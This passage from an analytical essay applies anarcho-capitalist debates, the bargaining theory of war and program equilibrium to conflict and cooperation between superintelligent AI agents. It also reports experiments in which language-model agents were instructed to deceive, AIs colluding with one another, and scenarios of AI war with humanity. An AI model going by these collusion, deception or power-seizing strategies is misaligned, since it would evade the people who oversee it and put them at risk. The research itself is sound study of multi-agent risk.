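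Roy Childs replied in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977) that the same process could run backwards. Suppose a newcomer copies the dominant agency's methods exactly. Nozick allows the dominant agency to forbid only unreliable methods, so it has no grounds to forbid this rival. The rival owes nobody compensation and can charge less. Customers move to it, and the state shrinks back into one agency among several. Rothbard also denied that a shared court amounts to a monopoly, because the agencies can choose a different appeals judge next time.

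Childs's reply works against Nozick because he and Nozick both assume that the dominant agency respects a moral limit on whom it may forbid. A superintelligence that had beaten all its rivals might respect no such limit. The first step of Nozick's argument, in which customers leave the losing agency for the winning one, does not depend on morality.

Friedman guesses that an area the size of the United States would have closer to 10,000 agencies than 3, because existing police forces that serve a million people seem too large to be efficient. In a comment on Econlib (2005), he added that economies of scale probably continue to larger sizes in violent conflict than in enforcing rights. If so, small agencies can prosper when most of the work is catching thieves, but large ones have the advantage when agencies must be ready to fight one another.

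### Would the agencies form a cartel?

Even if no single agency wins, several might rule together. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the cooperation that keeps the peace among agencies would also let them collude. He calls protection a network industry because customers want rulings that other agencies will accept, so a protection agency, unlike a supermarket, can't do business without talking to its competitors.

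Cartels usually fail because members secretly cut prices or new firms enter. A network can expel the price-cutters and refuse to admit the new firms, and in this industry a firm outside the network has little to sell. A united network would also hold most of the society's weapons. Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, call the general problem the paradox of cooperation, since people who can organise well enough to do without a ruler can also organise to create one.

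Friedman (1994), in *Law as a Private Good*, defended the market. According to Mises Wire, he argued that agencies need only agreements between pairs of them, without any body that makes rules for them all. He also thought outlaw agencies would go out of business because they would have to settle every dispute by violence.

In his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen doubts that competition alone would ruin an agency that promised never to hand over its guilty customers, since some people would pay well for that. He agrees that such an agency would fail, but thinks this is because the others would attack it or cut it off, which they could also do to a firm that refused to join a cartel. He doesn't find a large number of agencies reassuring either. America already has many police forces, and he thinks the number of independent bodies with the last word in a dispute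 matters more. He also argues that if agencies are too scattered to collude, they can't punish renegades either.

Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, disputes this link by distinguishing two kinds of boycott. Agencies will refuse to deal with violent outlaws without being made to, because dealing with them could get employees killed. But an agency that refuses to deal with a cheap, honest newcomer gives up a profitable trade for the benefit of the whole industry, so that boycott has to be enforced. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in their published reply, *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, rely on the same distinction between self-enforcing interaction and interaction that needs enforcement.

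Caplan accepts that a strong network can make members join boycotts that hurt their own interests. A bank can hardly issue credit cards without a network like Visa, so Visa could punish it severely. An economist with a secure job, however, loses little by leaving the American Economic Association. Caplan expects that protection agencies would also lose relatively little by leaving their network. Most crime is local, so twenty agencies in Los Angeles would have many disputes with each other and few with agencies in Boston. They would also earn much of their income from patrols and guards, which need no network. He describes these points as somewhat speculative.

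### The confrontation game

Cowen and Sutter accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but think that arbitration takes a good deal more than Caplan and Stringham suppose. In their example, a woman protected by an agency called Able says that someone protected by another agency, Baker, has wronged her. Able can challenge, which means pursuing the claim by force if necessary, or back down. Baker can challenge by defending its customer just as aggressively, or back down. They rank the outcomes for each agency from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and these ranks fit their description:

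| Confrontation game | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Able challenges | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Able backs down | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

This is a game of chicken, with one equilibrium in which Baker yields to Able and another in which Able yields to Baker. Both are peaceful, but if Baker's customer is guilty, he goes unpunished in the second. The payoffs in the table do not favour the innocent side. Without an arbitrator, Cowen and Sutter expect the stronger agency to get its way.

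An arbitrator can change this without any police. Suppose the arbitrator rules for Able, and each agency expects the other to follow the ruling. Baker now expects a challenge, so it backs down and gets 2, because fighting would get it only 1. Able expects Baker to back down, so it challenges and gets 4. Neither gains by ignoring the ruling. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players base their choices on a signal that both can see.

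If we treat the ranks as payoffs, each agency averages 3 when each wins half of the rulings. In the game's third equilibrium, which uses no signal, each agency challenges at random half of the time, so they fight in one dispute out of four and each averages only 2.5.

A coin toss would prevent these fights just as well as a judge, but a judge's rulings can depend on evidence about who did what. The agencies may also ignore him. If Baker is sure that Able will challenge regardless of the ruling, Baker does best to yield every time. Repeated disputes make this worse, because an agency that always yields loses its customers, so each has a reason to fight early on and become the one others yield to.

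All of this depends on fighting being worse than backing down. Cowen and Sutter find this plausible because the profit from one customer is small compared with the cost of even a moderately violent clash. If fights were always cheap, they would expect anarcho-capitalism to be quite violent.

### Shutting out a newcomer

To keep an arbitrator in business, the agencies have to decide who belongs to the arrangement, who may judge, which rules apply and when to expel a member. Cowen and Sutter argue that a network able to decide these things can also vote to keep out a new agency, which they call Young Guns. Members refuse to arbitrate with it and challenge it in every dispute. Young Guns must then either fight constantly, which is expensive, or always back down, which makes it useless to its customers.

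Able might prefer a quiet deal with Young Guns, and Caplan's distinction between boycotts suggests that it would make one. Cowen and Sutter give several reasons why it might not. The network can threaten to expel Able, or to stop hiring any arbitrator who works for outsiders, which makes secret deals easier to detect. Able also has its own reasons to stand firm, since it gets 4 if Young Guns yields and may lose customers to a tougher agency if it gives way. The network could also use the threat of expulsion to make a member change its laws, such as by forcing an agency that allows drugs to ban them.

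Cowen and Sutter's historical examples include merchant guilds and the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to make football less violent. The association later limited what colleges could give their athletes, and in 1952 it approved measures to punish members who paid players. Cowen and Sutter also count the existence of governments everywhere as evidence. This is weaker support for their mechanism, because governments would be just as common if most had begun by conquest.

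By the end, the two sides disagree mainly about how strong the network would be. Cowen and Sutter concede that it might be unable to fix prices at first, because members can hide price cuts and expelling them is costly. They also accept that the folk theorem allows peaceful outcomes without coercion. According to Cowen, Friedman concedes that a network could use aggressive force to stay dominant but doubts that it would. In his own book, Friedman accepts that a conspiracy might be practical if there were only two or three agencies.

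### Hanson's compromise

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) agrees with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But he thinks even a small chance of severe collusion is enough to put most people off. He proposes that people buy enforcement, judgment and law itself from private firms, under a central government whose only tasks would be to stop the firms from colluding and to defend the territory against invasion. Hanson thinks public opinion could hold a government to these tasks if people saw no other task as legitimate.

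For human societies this is a real middle position, since most industries have private firms and a public regulator. It is harder to apply to superintelligences, because a regulator that could break up a coalition of them would have to be stronger than the coalition. It would then be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, with few duties. Public opinion would restrain it only if it needed the cooperation of agents who might refuse to help it exceed those duties.

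### Agents that are their own agencies

In Friedman's account, a customer who dislikes the wars of one protection agency, Tannahelp, can hire another, Murbard. He compares this to a world in which everyone lives in a house trailer and can change countries at no cost. If the president of France announced conscription and new military taxes, almost everyone would leave overnight. But a superintelligence that defends its own territory is both the agency and its only customer. If it goes to war with another superintelligence, it has no other customers to lose, and copies of it that share its goal have no reason to leave.

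Much of Friedman's argument is about customers who leave, so much of it does not apply to A. His point about the direct losses from fighting still applies, because A would lose energy and digits of pi in its own wars, whereas a king can often make his subjects bear the losses from his. A also has no employees who might take bribes to let a thief go.

People sometimes keep order by enforcing rules themselves. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law*, Friedman draws on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over straying cattle by local custom and ignored the law. A victim would first tell others that the owner was a bad neighbour, and might then move the animals somewhere inconvenient. Friedman sees this as a simpler version of his market for law. But the gossip worked because other neighbours heard it, and if A and B are the only two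 agents, nobody else can refuse to deal with a cheat.

A few more agents would help with this but would make a cartel easier. Caplan thinks six or ten roughly equal firms could manage with separate agreements between pairs, and so would have no central body able to punish those who refuse to collude. Cowen and Sutter's account depends on incumbents being able to organise against a newcomer, and A and B might do so easily if someone built a third superintelligence. The newcomer would be in the position of Young Guns. It might be weakest on the day it started running, so the incumbents would have a reason to act early.

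Rothbard argues that even if agencies clashed, they could never use weapons of mass destruction, because they work in the same cities and would blow themselves up. The same risk would protect A and B if their machines were mixed together throughout the star system. But if A held the inner planets and B the outer ones, each could destroy the other's territory without damaging its own, as countries can.

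The stakes may also be much larger than a television, which Dawn can easily do without. Suppose A and B dispute a planet worth 100 to each of them, and a fight would give them even odds of winning, but each would lose 20 in the fighting whoever won. Fighting is then worth 30 to B and backing down is worth nothing, so B has no reason to accept a ruling that gives A the whole planet. Backing down now ranks 1 and fighting ranks 2, the reverse of their earlier ranks, so the confrontation game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

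When the stakes are large, a bribe can also be worth more to a judge than the business he would lose by taking it. Friedman says that a court which sold its verdicts would destroy itself by losing its customers. But suppose a judge hears one case per period, earns 1 unit per case, and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that his future fees are worth 9 to him. If the planet is worth 100, A could offer him 50 for it and still come out far ahead. If A and B divided the planet into a hundred parts worth 1 each and took a separate dispute over each part to court, no single verdict would be worth buying or fighting over. A might still try to take the parts one after another, so B would have to treat the first theft as Friedman's farmer treats a demand for tribute.

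Another problem is that Schelling points depend on how people classify things. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, Friedman asks which number two people would pick from a list that includes 2, 9, 25, 69, 73 and 100 if they had to match without talking. Two mathematicians will probably pick 2, the only even prime, and other people will probably pick 100. They can match because they classify numbers in a few shared ways. Friedman writes that "to a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique", so no number would stand out to such a mind. He expects violence to be especially likely where cultures meet, because people there classify things differently.

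If this is right, greater intelligence could make it harder to settle on a boundary, at least between agents that think in unfamiliar ways. Two superintelligences that both learned from human writing might share enough categories to avoid the problem. They could also agree on a list of categories before dividing anything, but each would push for a list that favoured it.

### If bargaining cost almost nothing

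Friedman doubts that a hundred agencies could negotiate a single outcome that was best for all their customers, so he expects private law to do badly on problems such as pollution. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining on that scale nearly free. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy.

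In Krier's main example, your agent knows that your child has asthma and announces a high price for diesel trucks to enter your street. A delivery truck's agent compares this price with the cost of another route, then either pays you and your neighbours or sends the truck the other way. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price to a factory that wanted to increase its emissions. Agents that bargained like this for superintelligences might solve the whalers' problem, because every party affected by a deal could have a say in it.

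These agents work for people who live under a state, and Krier says that they need one. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay. The state also defines the basic property rights from which the bargaining starts, and it stops people who would rather release a pathogen than bargain. Where a lawsuit would cost more than the contract is worth, he suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a program holds the payment until both sides have done their part. Escrow could replace a court between A and B only if neither could seize what the program held.

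Krier also acknowledges that nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign, so those who hold power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking such promises more politically damaging. That damage would matter to a ruler who depends on soldiers, taxpayers or voters, but not to a superintelligence that could defeat all the others together.

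## Why rational agents might still fight: the bargaining theory of war

Anarcho-capitalists expect rival agencies to arbitrate because fighting is expensive. States have also known that war is expensive, yet they have fought anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states would fight when both sides take the losses into account. He treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out rulers who gain from wars while their subjects bear the losses. This is a large omission for human states, but it matters less for A and B, which would bear the losses from their own wars.

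### A division that both prefer to war

Suppose A and B dispute a planet worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6, and each loses 0.1 in the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any division that leaves A less than 0.7. Both would rather accept a share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 than fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the costs of war, it runs from

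p − c_A to p + c_B

The width of the range is the total cost of the war, here 0.2. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, so a stronger A gets more of the planet but has no more reason to fight for it. Such a division need not be fair or lawful, since it reflects what each side could take by force.

On this account, an explanation of why A and B fight must include what stops them from agreeing on, say, 0.6, as well as the lack of a ruler to stop them from fighting. Fearon offers three explanations: each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it, one side would later break its promises, or the prize can't be divided. He finds the third the least convincing.

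### Reasons to bluff

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A demands at least 0.5 of the planet and B at least 0.6, which adds up to more than one planet. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must come from something that only one of them knows. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie to get a better deal.

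Suppose A can make one final demand but doesn't know how much B would lose in a war. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is tough and would lose only 0.1, and a 70% chance that B is weak and would lose 0.3. A tough B would let A have up to 0.7, and a weak B up to 0.9. Demanding 0.7 gets A 0.7 for certain. Demanding 0.9 gets it 0.9 from a weak B and a war worth 0.5 against a tough one, for an average of 0.78. So A demands 0.9 and accepts a 30% risk of war. Asking B first doesn't help, because a weak B would also claim to be tough. To be believed, a tough B has to do something that a weak B would not risk, such as mobilising its forces, and that may itself start the war.

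Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not simply announce this, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining its war plans would have made victory harder.

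*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that these bargaining failures come from agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not remove them by default. However, superintelligences might be better at proving their claims. If strength is easy to prove, the strongest agents will prove theirs. Others will then take silence as a sign of weakness, which gives all but the weakest a reason to prove their strength too. Clifton points out that this can fail when the proof would also expose a vulnerability or a secret weapon. In that case, the agents might let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what a deal requires.

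Better information doesn't always favour peace, though. Powell (2006) observes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that during 1939 Britain became more confident both that it understood what Hitler wanted and that it would rather fight than grant it. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by a lack of information, since after a few years each side usually knows the other's strength and tactics well. Powell concludes that many wars need an explanation that would hold even if neither side had secrets.

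### When one side is about to become stronger

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the planet yields 1 unit of value in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period gets the yield from both. Agent A would have a 0.2 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.9 chance in the second. Each side loses 0.1 units if they fight in either period.

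| | A (rising) | B (declining) |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Most generous peace A can be trusted to keep | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

A can give B the whole planet, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it won't accept less, and B can count on no more than 0.2. B therefore gets at most 1.2 from peace and 1.5 from war, so it attacks.

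A would gladly make concessions to avoid this. If B got 1.6 over the two periods and A got 0.4, both would do better than in a war. But A would have to accept 0.4 in the second period, when it could get 0.8 by fighting. B knows this, and A knows that B knows. Neither has misjudged anything, so letting each read the other's plans would not prevent the war. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is strong, not because it expects A to attack later.

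Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in power exceeds what the sides would save by not fighting. In the example, what A can secure by force rises from 0.3 to 0.8, a shift of 0.5, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance rose to 0.5 instead of 0.9, A could credibly promise B a total of 1.6, which would be enough for a deal.

The same condition covers surprise attacks. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. For A and B, suppose A wins the planet with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, with costs still at 0.1 each. A then needs a share of at least 0.65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 0.45 to leave A alone. Both would prefer a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B over open war, but each would do better by striking first. Powell treats this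 as a shift in power too, because an agent that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war by itself. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who had extreme views about that advantage, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

### Agents that improve themselves

A human state usually takes decades to overtake a rival. An agent that can redesign itself might do so in weeks. If B learns that its rival A will finish a major redesign next month, B is in the position of the declining side in the table. A therefore has a reason to hide the redesign, which gives B reason to suspect one even when there isn't any.

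Patience, which helps to keep the peace in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, makes this worse, because patient agents also care more about being weak in the future. In Fearon's version of the model, which has no last period and lets the rising side set the terms, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ and δ is the discount factor. Suppose A's chance is about to rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and a war would cost B half of one period's prize. With δ at 0.5 B has no reason to attack, but with δ at 0.9 it does. A war that costs a fixed amount is cheap to an agent that cares about the next billion years.

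The result changes if war does lasting damage. In Powell's version, war permanently destroys a share d of everything, and very patient agents fight over a single jump in A's chance of winning only if the jump is bigger than d / (1 − d). They would fight over a jump of more than 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of everything, but no jump would be big enough if it destroys half. So a war that permanently ruined much of the star system would be easier for A and B to avoid than one that destroyed only a few years' output.

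A could also try to reassure B by giving up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that states that took territory in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Superintelligences might do this more easily, since A could send B a copy of the redesign instead of ceding territory. B would still have to believe that the copy was complete and safe to run.

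Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell reports Fearon's result that if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and war never breaks out. War requires a concession that shifts the balance sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass. A and B might therefore divide ordinary hardware peacefully, one machine at a time, but fight over a discovery that suddenly made one of them much stronger.

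Recent work on human governments racing to build AI uses the same reasoning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the first country to build superintelligence would probably gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could hold it to earlier promises. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to attack before that happened, even if they would accept a guaranteed share of the benefits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to show in advance that it would not use such an advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty. The rival doesn't know whether the state is restrained, and decides whether to attack after seeing the state's signal. Inspection could help if it revealed that the state was restrained, because the state would then have no wish to break its promise. It would not help in the two-period example, where both sides already know that A wants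 to take more.

### Prizes that can't be divided

Fearon argues that A and B can compromise even if both want a single object that is useless in pieces. They could take turns with it, compensate the loser with something else, or draw lots. Powell goes further and argues that such a dispute is really a commitment problem. War is a lottery that destroys part of what is at stake, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no fighting. If A wins with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.3.

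If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result and 0.3 by fighting. The losing side has the same incentive to fight when a court awards the whole planet to the other, which is why the planet case was so much harder than the stolen television. If the winner gets a position from which it could destroy the loser, the loser has even less reason to accept the result, because it might never get another chance to fight.

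### Armed peace can cost more than war

Peace between armed rivals is expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower feared that if the expense continued indefinitely, it would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

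The guns-and-butter model shows how this could apply to A and B. With the decisiveness parameter at 0.5, each spends 33 of its 100 units on weapons in every period and keeps 67. Suppose they fight once at even odds, the war permanently destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner no longer needs weapons. The winner then has 160 units per period, so each side expects 80 from fighting. Both prefer this to the 67 they keep under the armed truce. Each would have 100 if both disarmed, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed. If war destroyed more than a third of everything, both would prefer the truce to war.

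### Why capability may not be enough

The essay on conflict already cited is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. The series distinguishes two claims, either of which would be enough for very capable AIs to end up in a destructive conflict. "Capabilities aren't Sufficient" is the claim that AIs able to start a war that is costly for all of them might still be unable to avoid it. "Conflict isn't Costly" is the claim that at least one of them might not prefer any available settlement to the war.

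Rational agents might still fight because of private information, commitment problems or miscoordination. Superintelligences might avoid these problems by opening themselves to inspection or building a successor designed to carry out a treaty. Clifton and his co-authors take this possibility seriously but see three obstacles. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that stops to do so may fall behind a rival. Early AIs may also learn how to start wars before they learn how to inspect each other. And a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may be so hard to summarise that nobody can easily verify it.

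Agents could fail to coordinate even if they could inspect each other perfectly and make perfectly binding promises. Suppose A, expecting B to give way, binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 of the planet. B, expecting the same of A, binds itself to accept no less than 0.45. Each demand is within the bargaining range, but together they come to 1.10. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. That ability would help with the two-period example, but it would make these incompatible demands more dangerous, since neither agent could back down. The agents might avoid this by committing in advance to a fallback, such as another procedure to use if their first demands conflict, but they would still have to choose compatible fallbacks.

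### What the agents want

The second claim depends on the agents' terminal goals. So far each agent has cared only about its own share. Now suppose B also wants to prevent anyone from computing pi, and loses k units of value for each unit of the planet that A uses to compute it. The odds and costs of war are the same as in the first example, and A's losses in a war reduce how much pi it can compute.

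| How much B minds pi | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| k = 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| k = 3 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| B cares about nothing else | 0.50 only |

The range shrinks because a war also destroys some of what B wants destroyed. In the last row, no division leaves both agents better off than fighting, and a small misjudgement by either would be enough to start a war. B behaves like a spiteful agent here, although it bears A no ill will. If both agents have goals of this kind and k is 1 for each, the only share left in the range is 0.6.

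A border settles a dispute between agents that each care only about what happens on their own side. It does much less for an agent whose goal covers the whole star system. Someone who wants to end torture everywhere gains little from a border if torture continues on the other side. Superintelligences with goals that resemble human morality might find it harder to compromise than ones that wanted only to compute pi or make paperclips. Agents with goals that cover the whole system would often have other goals too, so they could trade. If agent B objected to agent A computing pi, A might agree to compute less of it in return for more energy for something B doesn't mind, provided B could check how A used the energy.

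The amount an agent needs also matters. If B could do everything it wanted with a tenth of the planet, and would still lose a tenth of the value of success by going to war, it would accept any share above 0.03, which makes peace very easy. If instead A has a project that needs at least 0.8 of the planet and is worthless with less, no division works, because B would rather fight than give up more than 0.7. They then need a lottery that the loser will honour. Clifton and his co-authors also describe unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival for ever than accept anything except their preferred settlement. As with pure spite, they think this extreme unlikely, but training could produce milder versions. Selecting the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents may favour spite, because an AI can gain by lowering the others' scores.

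### From war with humanity to war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger AIs because a side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain, just as humans don't bargain with ants. This exclusion matters less for A and B, which might be similar in power to each other even if both were far more powerful than humans.

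Goldstein thinks war between humans and AIs would be especially likely because they would find it hard to agree on who would win, the AIs would be growing stronger, and the two sides would lack shared focal points for limiting a war once it began.

Goldstein's worry about who would win applies in part to A and B. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and test scores are weak evidence of fighting strength. But he also expects humans to be overconfident because many doubt that AIs could ever be real agents, a mistake superintelligences would be very unlikely to make about each other. They might also analyse evidence more similarly than humans and AIs would, especially if they had similar training.

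The worry about growing power carries over most fully. Goldstein lists steady gains from more data and computing power, sudden new abilities, and self-improvement. The balance between A and B depends on the difference in their growth. If both improve at the same rate, their odds against each other may hardly change, but each has a reason to fear that the other will make the next leap. Goldstein adds that a compromise over self-improvement is hard to find, because allowing an agent to improve a little also allows it to become a little more dangerous.

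His third worry may apply less between AIs. Human armies can limit a war by sparing civilians or stopping at a river, since each side can expect the same in return. An AI may have no civilians or cities to spare, so humans would have nothing equivalent to offer it. A and B would both have hardware and energy supplies, so they could agree not to attack certain kinds. But if their designs were very different, they might have no more in common with each other than with humans.

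### Would fully rational agents ever fight?

The opposing view is that war always wastes something, so agents that were rational enough would find a deal better for everyone and never start one. If A and B disagreed about who would win, they could pool their evidence, or simulate the war and divide the planet according to the result.

The view is persuasive for wars that start from honest mistakes. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders inferred from an opponent's stubbornness that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. Superintelligences would presumably make such inferences routinely, and so avoid some of the wars that humans have fought by mistake.

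But the two-period example is a counterexample to the general claim. Both agents are rational, have all the relevant information and agree on the odds, yet B still does best to attack. Simulating the war would only confirm B's reasoning, because the agents have no way to make A's promise binding. Rationality, as usually defined, doesn't include the ability to bind oneself and prove it to others, so the reply that a truly rational agent would keep such a promise relies on a stronger definition.

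With that addition the view becomes much stronger. Clifton and his co-authors cite a result about agents that have full information, can make their commitments conditional on each other's, and can use shared lotteries. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. As with the folk theorem, the agents may still fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and the result doesn't help agents that prefer war to every settlement. It also applies only once the agents can bind themselves. If rapid self-improvement comes first, the most dangerous shifts in power may happen before the agents can make binding commitments.

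## Agents that can read, bind or merge with one another

In the two-period example, B attacks because A can't prove today that it will keep its word tomorrow. Human states have the same problem, since nobody can read a government's future decisions. But a software agent's decisions follow from its code, so another agent might be able to predict them by reading the code. If so, A and B might be able to trust each other without a court.

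### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma only once, so neither can punish the other later. Each submits a program to choose its move, and each program reads the other's text before deciding. Both agents submit the same program, which respects the boundary if the other program's text is identical to its own and seizes otherwise.

Both programs then respect the boundary, and each agent gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a mismatch and seizes, so A gets at most 1. The same goes for B, so neither gains by changing its program. Unlike grim trigger, this arrangement doesn't require the agents to meet again or to be patient. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such pairs in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the matching program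 itself to earlier work by Howard and McAfee.

It is also very fragile. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into warring cliques. A and B could agree on a text in advance, but two agents that had never spoken would almost certainly have different texts.

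### Proof and simulation

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which respects the boundary if it can prove that the other program will too, and otherwise seizes. FairBot can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gives the answer. Take a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and any statement P. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Now let P be "both programs respect the boundary":

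1. If P is provable, A's program can find a proof that B's will respect the boundary, so A's program respects it.
2. B's program respects it for the same reason.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the system can prove this by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both searches succeed and both programs respect the boundary.

This works even if the two programs are written in different languages. Critch extended the approach to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

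A program's default move when it finds no proof matters a lot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider a more trusting program, which respects the boundary unless it can prove that the other will seize. When two of these meet, Löb's theorem implies that each finds a proof that the other will seize, so both seize. When a trusting program meets a FairBot, the FairBot seizes and the trusting program doesn't. Swapping the words "respect" and "seize" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two must therefore make opposite moves, and the FairBot must be the one that seizes because it is never exploited.

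Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. If A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, the process never ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that avoids this. With some small probability, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If this probability is 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average. An agent that always seizes gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by submitting the same program. With three agents, the simple version may never finish, because each simulation starts 1.9 more on average.

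### How well language models do this

Human programmers have found it hard to write programs that benefit from reading each other's code. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which 21 programs could read their opponents' code. He reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the top three ignored the code and moved at random.

Language models can read such programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were missing, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly every name in the code. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

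Whether 88% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose B's program respects the boundary whenever it predicts that A's will, and that it predicts correctly with probability q. A gets 2q on average if its program respects the boundary, and 3(1 − q) + q if it seizes. Respecting the boundary is better for A when q is above 75%. If a successful seizure were worth 10 instead of 3, q would have to be above 91%.

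Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs. In one test, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that cooperated with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. In another test, agents built on Kimi K2 rewrote their programs over ten rounds after reading their opponent's previous program. Some had instructions to cooperate where possible, some to deceive where useful, and some only to maximise their score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where high-scoring types spread, either cooperators or deceivers could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, but the score-maximisers won in a coin-collecting game.

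Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. For each pairing, a language model read both strategies and applied the first to determine whether to share a sum with the second or keep it all. The best strategy, which shared with those that would share with it, scored 59. Always sharing scored 48, and always taking came last with 40.

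Models may also cooperate because they believe they think alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for their similarity to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. This roughly fits a simple calculation that treats the score as the chance that the other player makes the same choice. With the game's payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50% if the other player otherwise defects, and above 75% if it otherwise does the opposite. But GPT-5.4 mini always defected, typically reasoning that its choice could not affect the other player's. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, so a rival might be able to exploit them by falsely claiming to be similar.

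### The code on show may not be the code that runs

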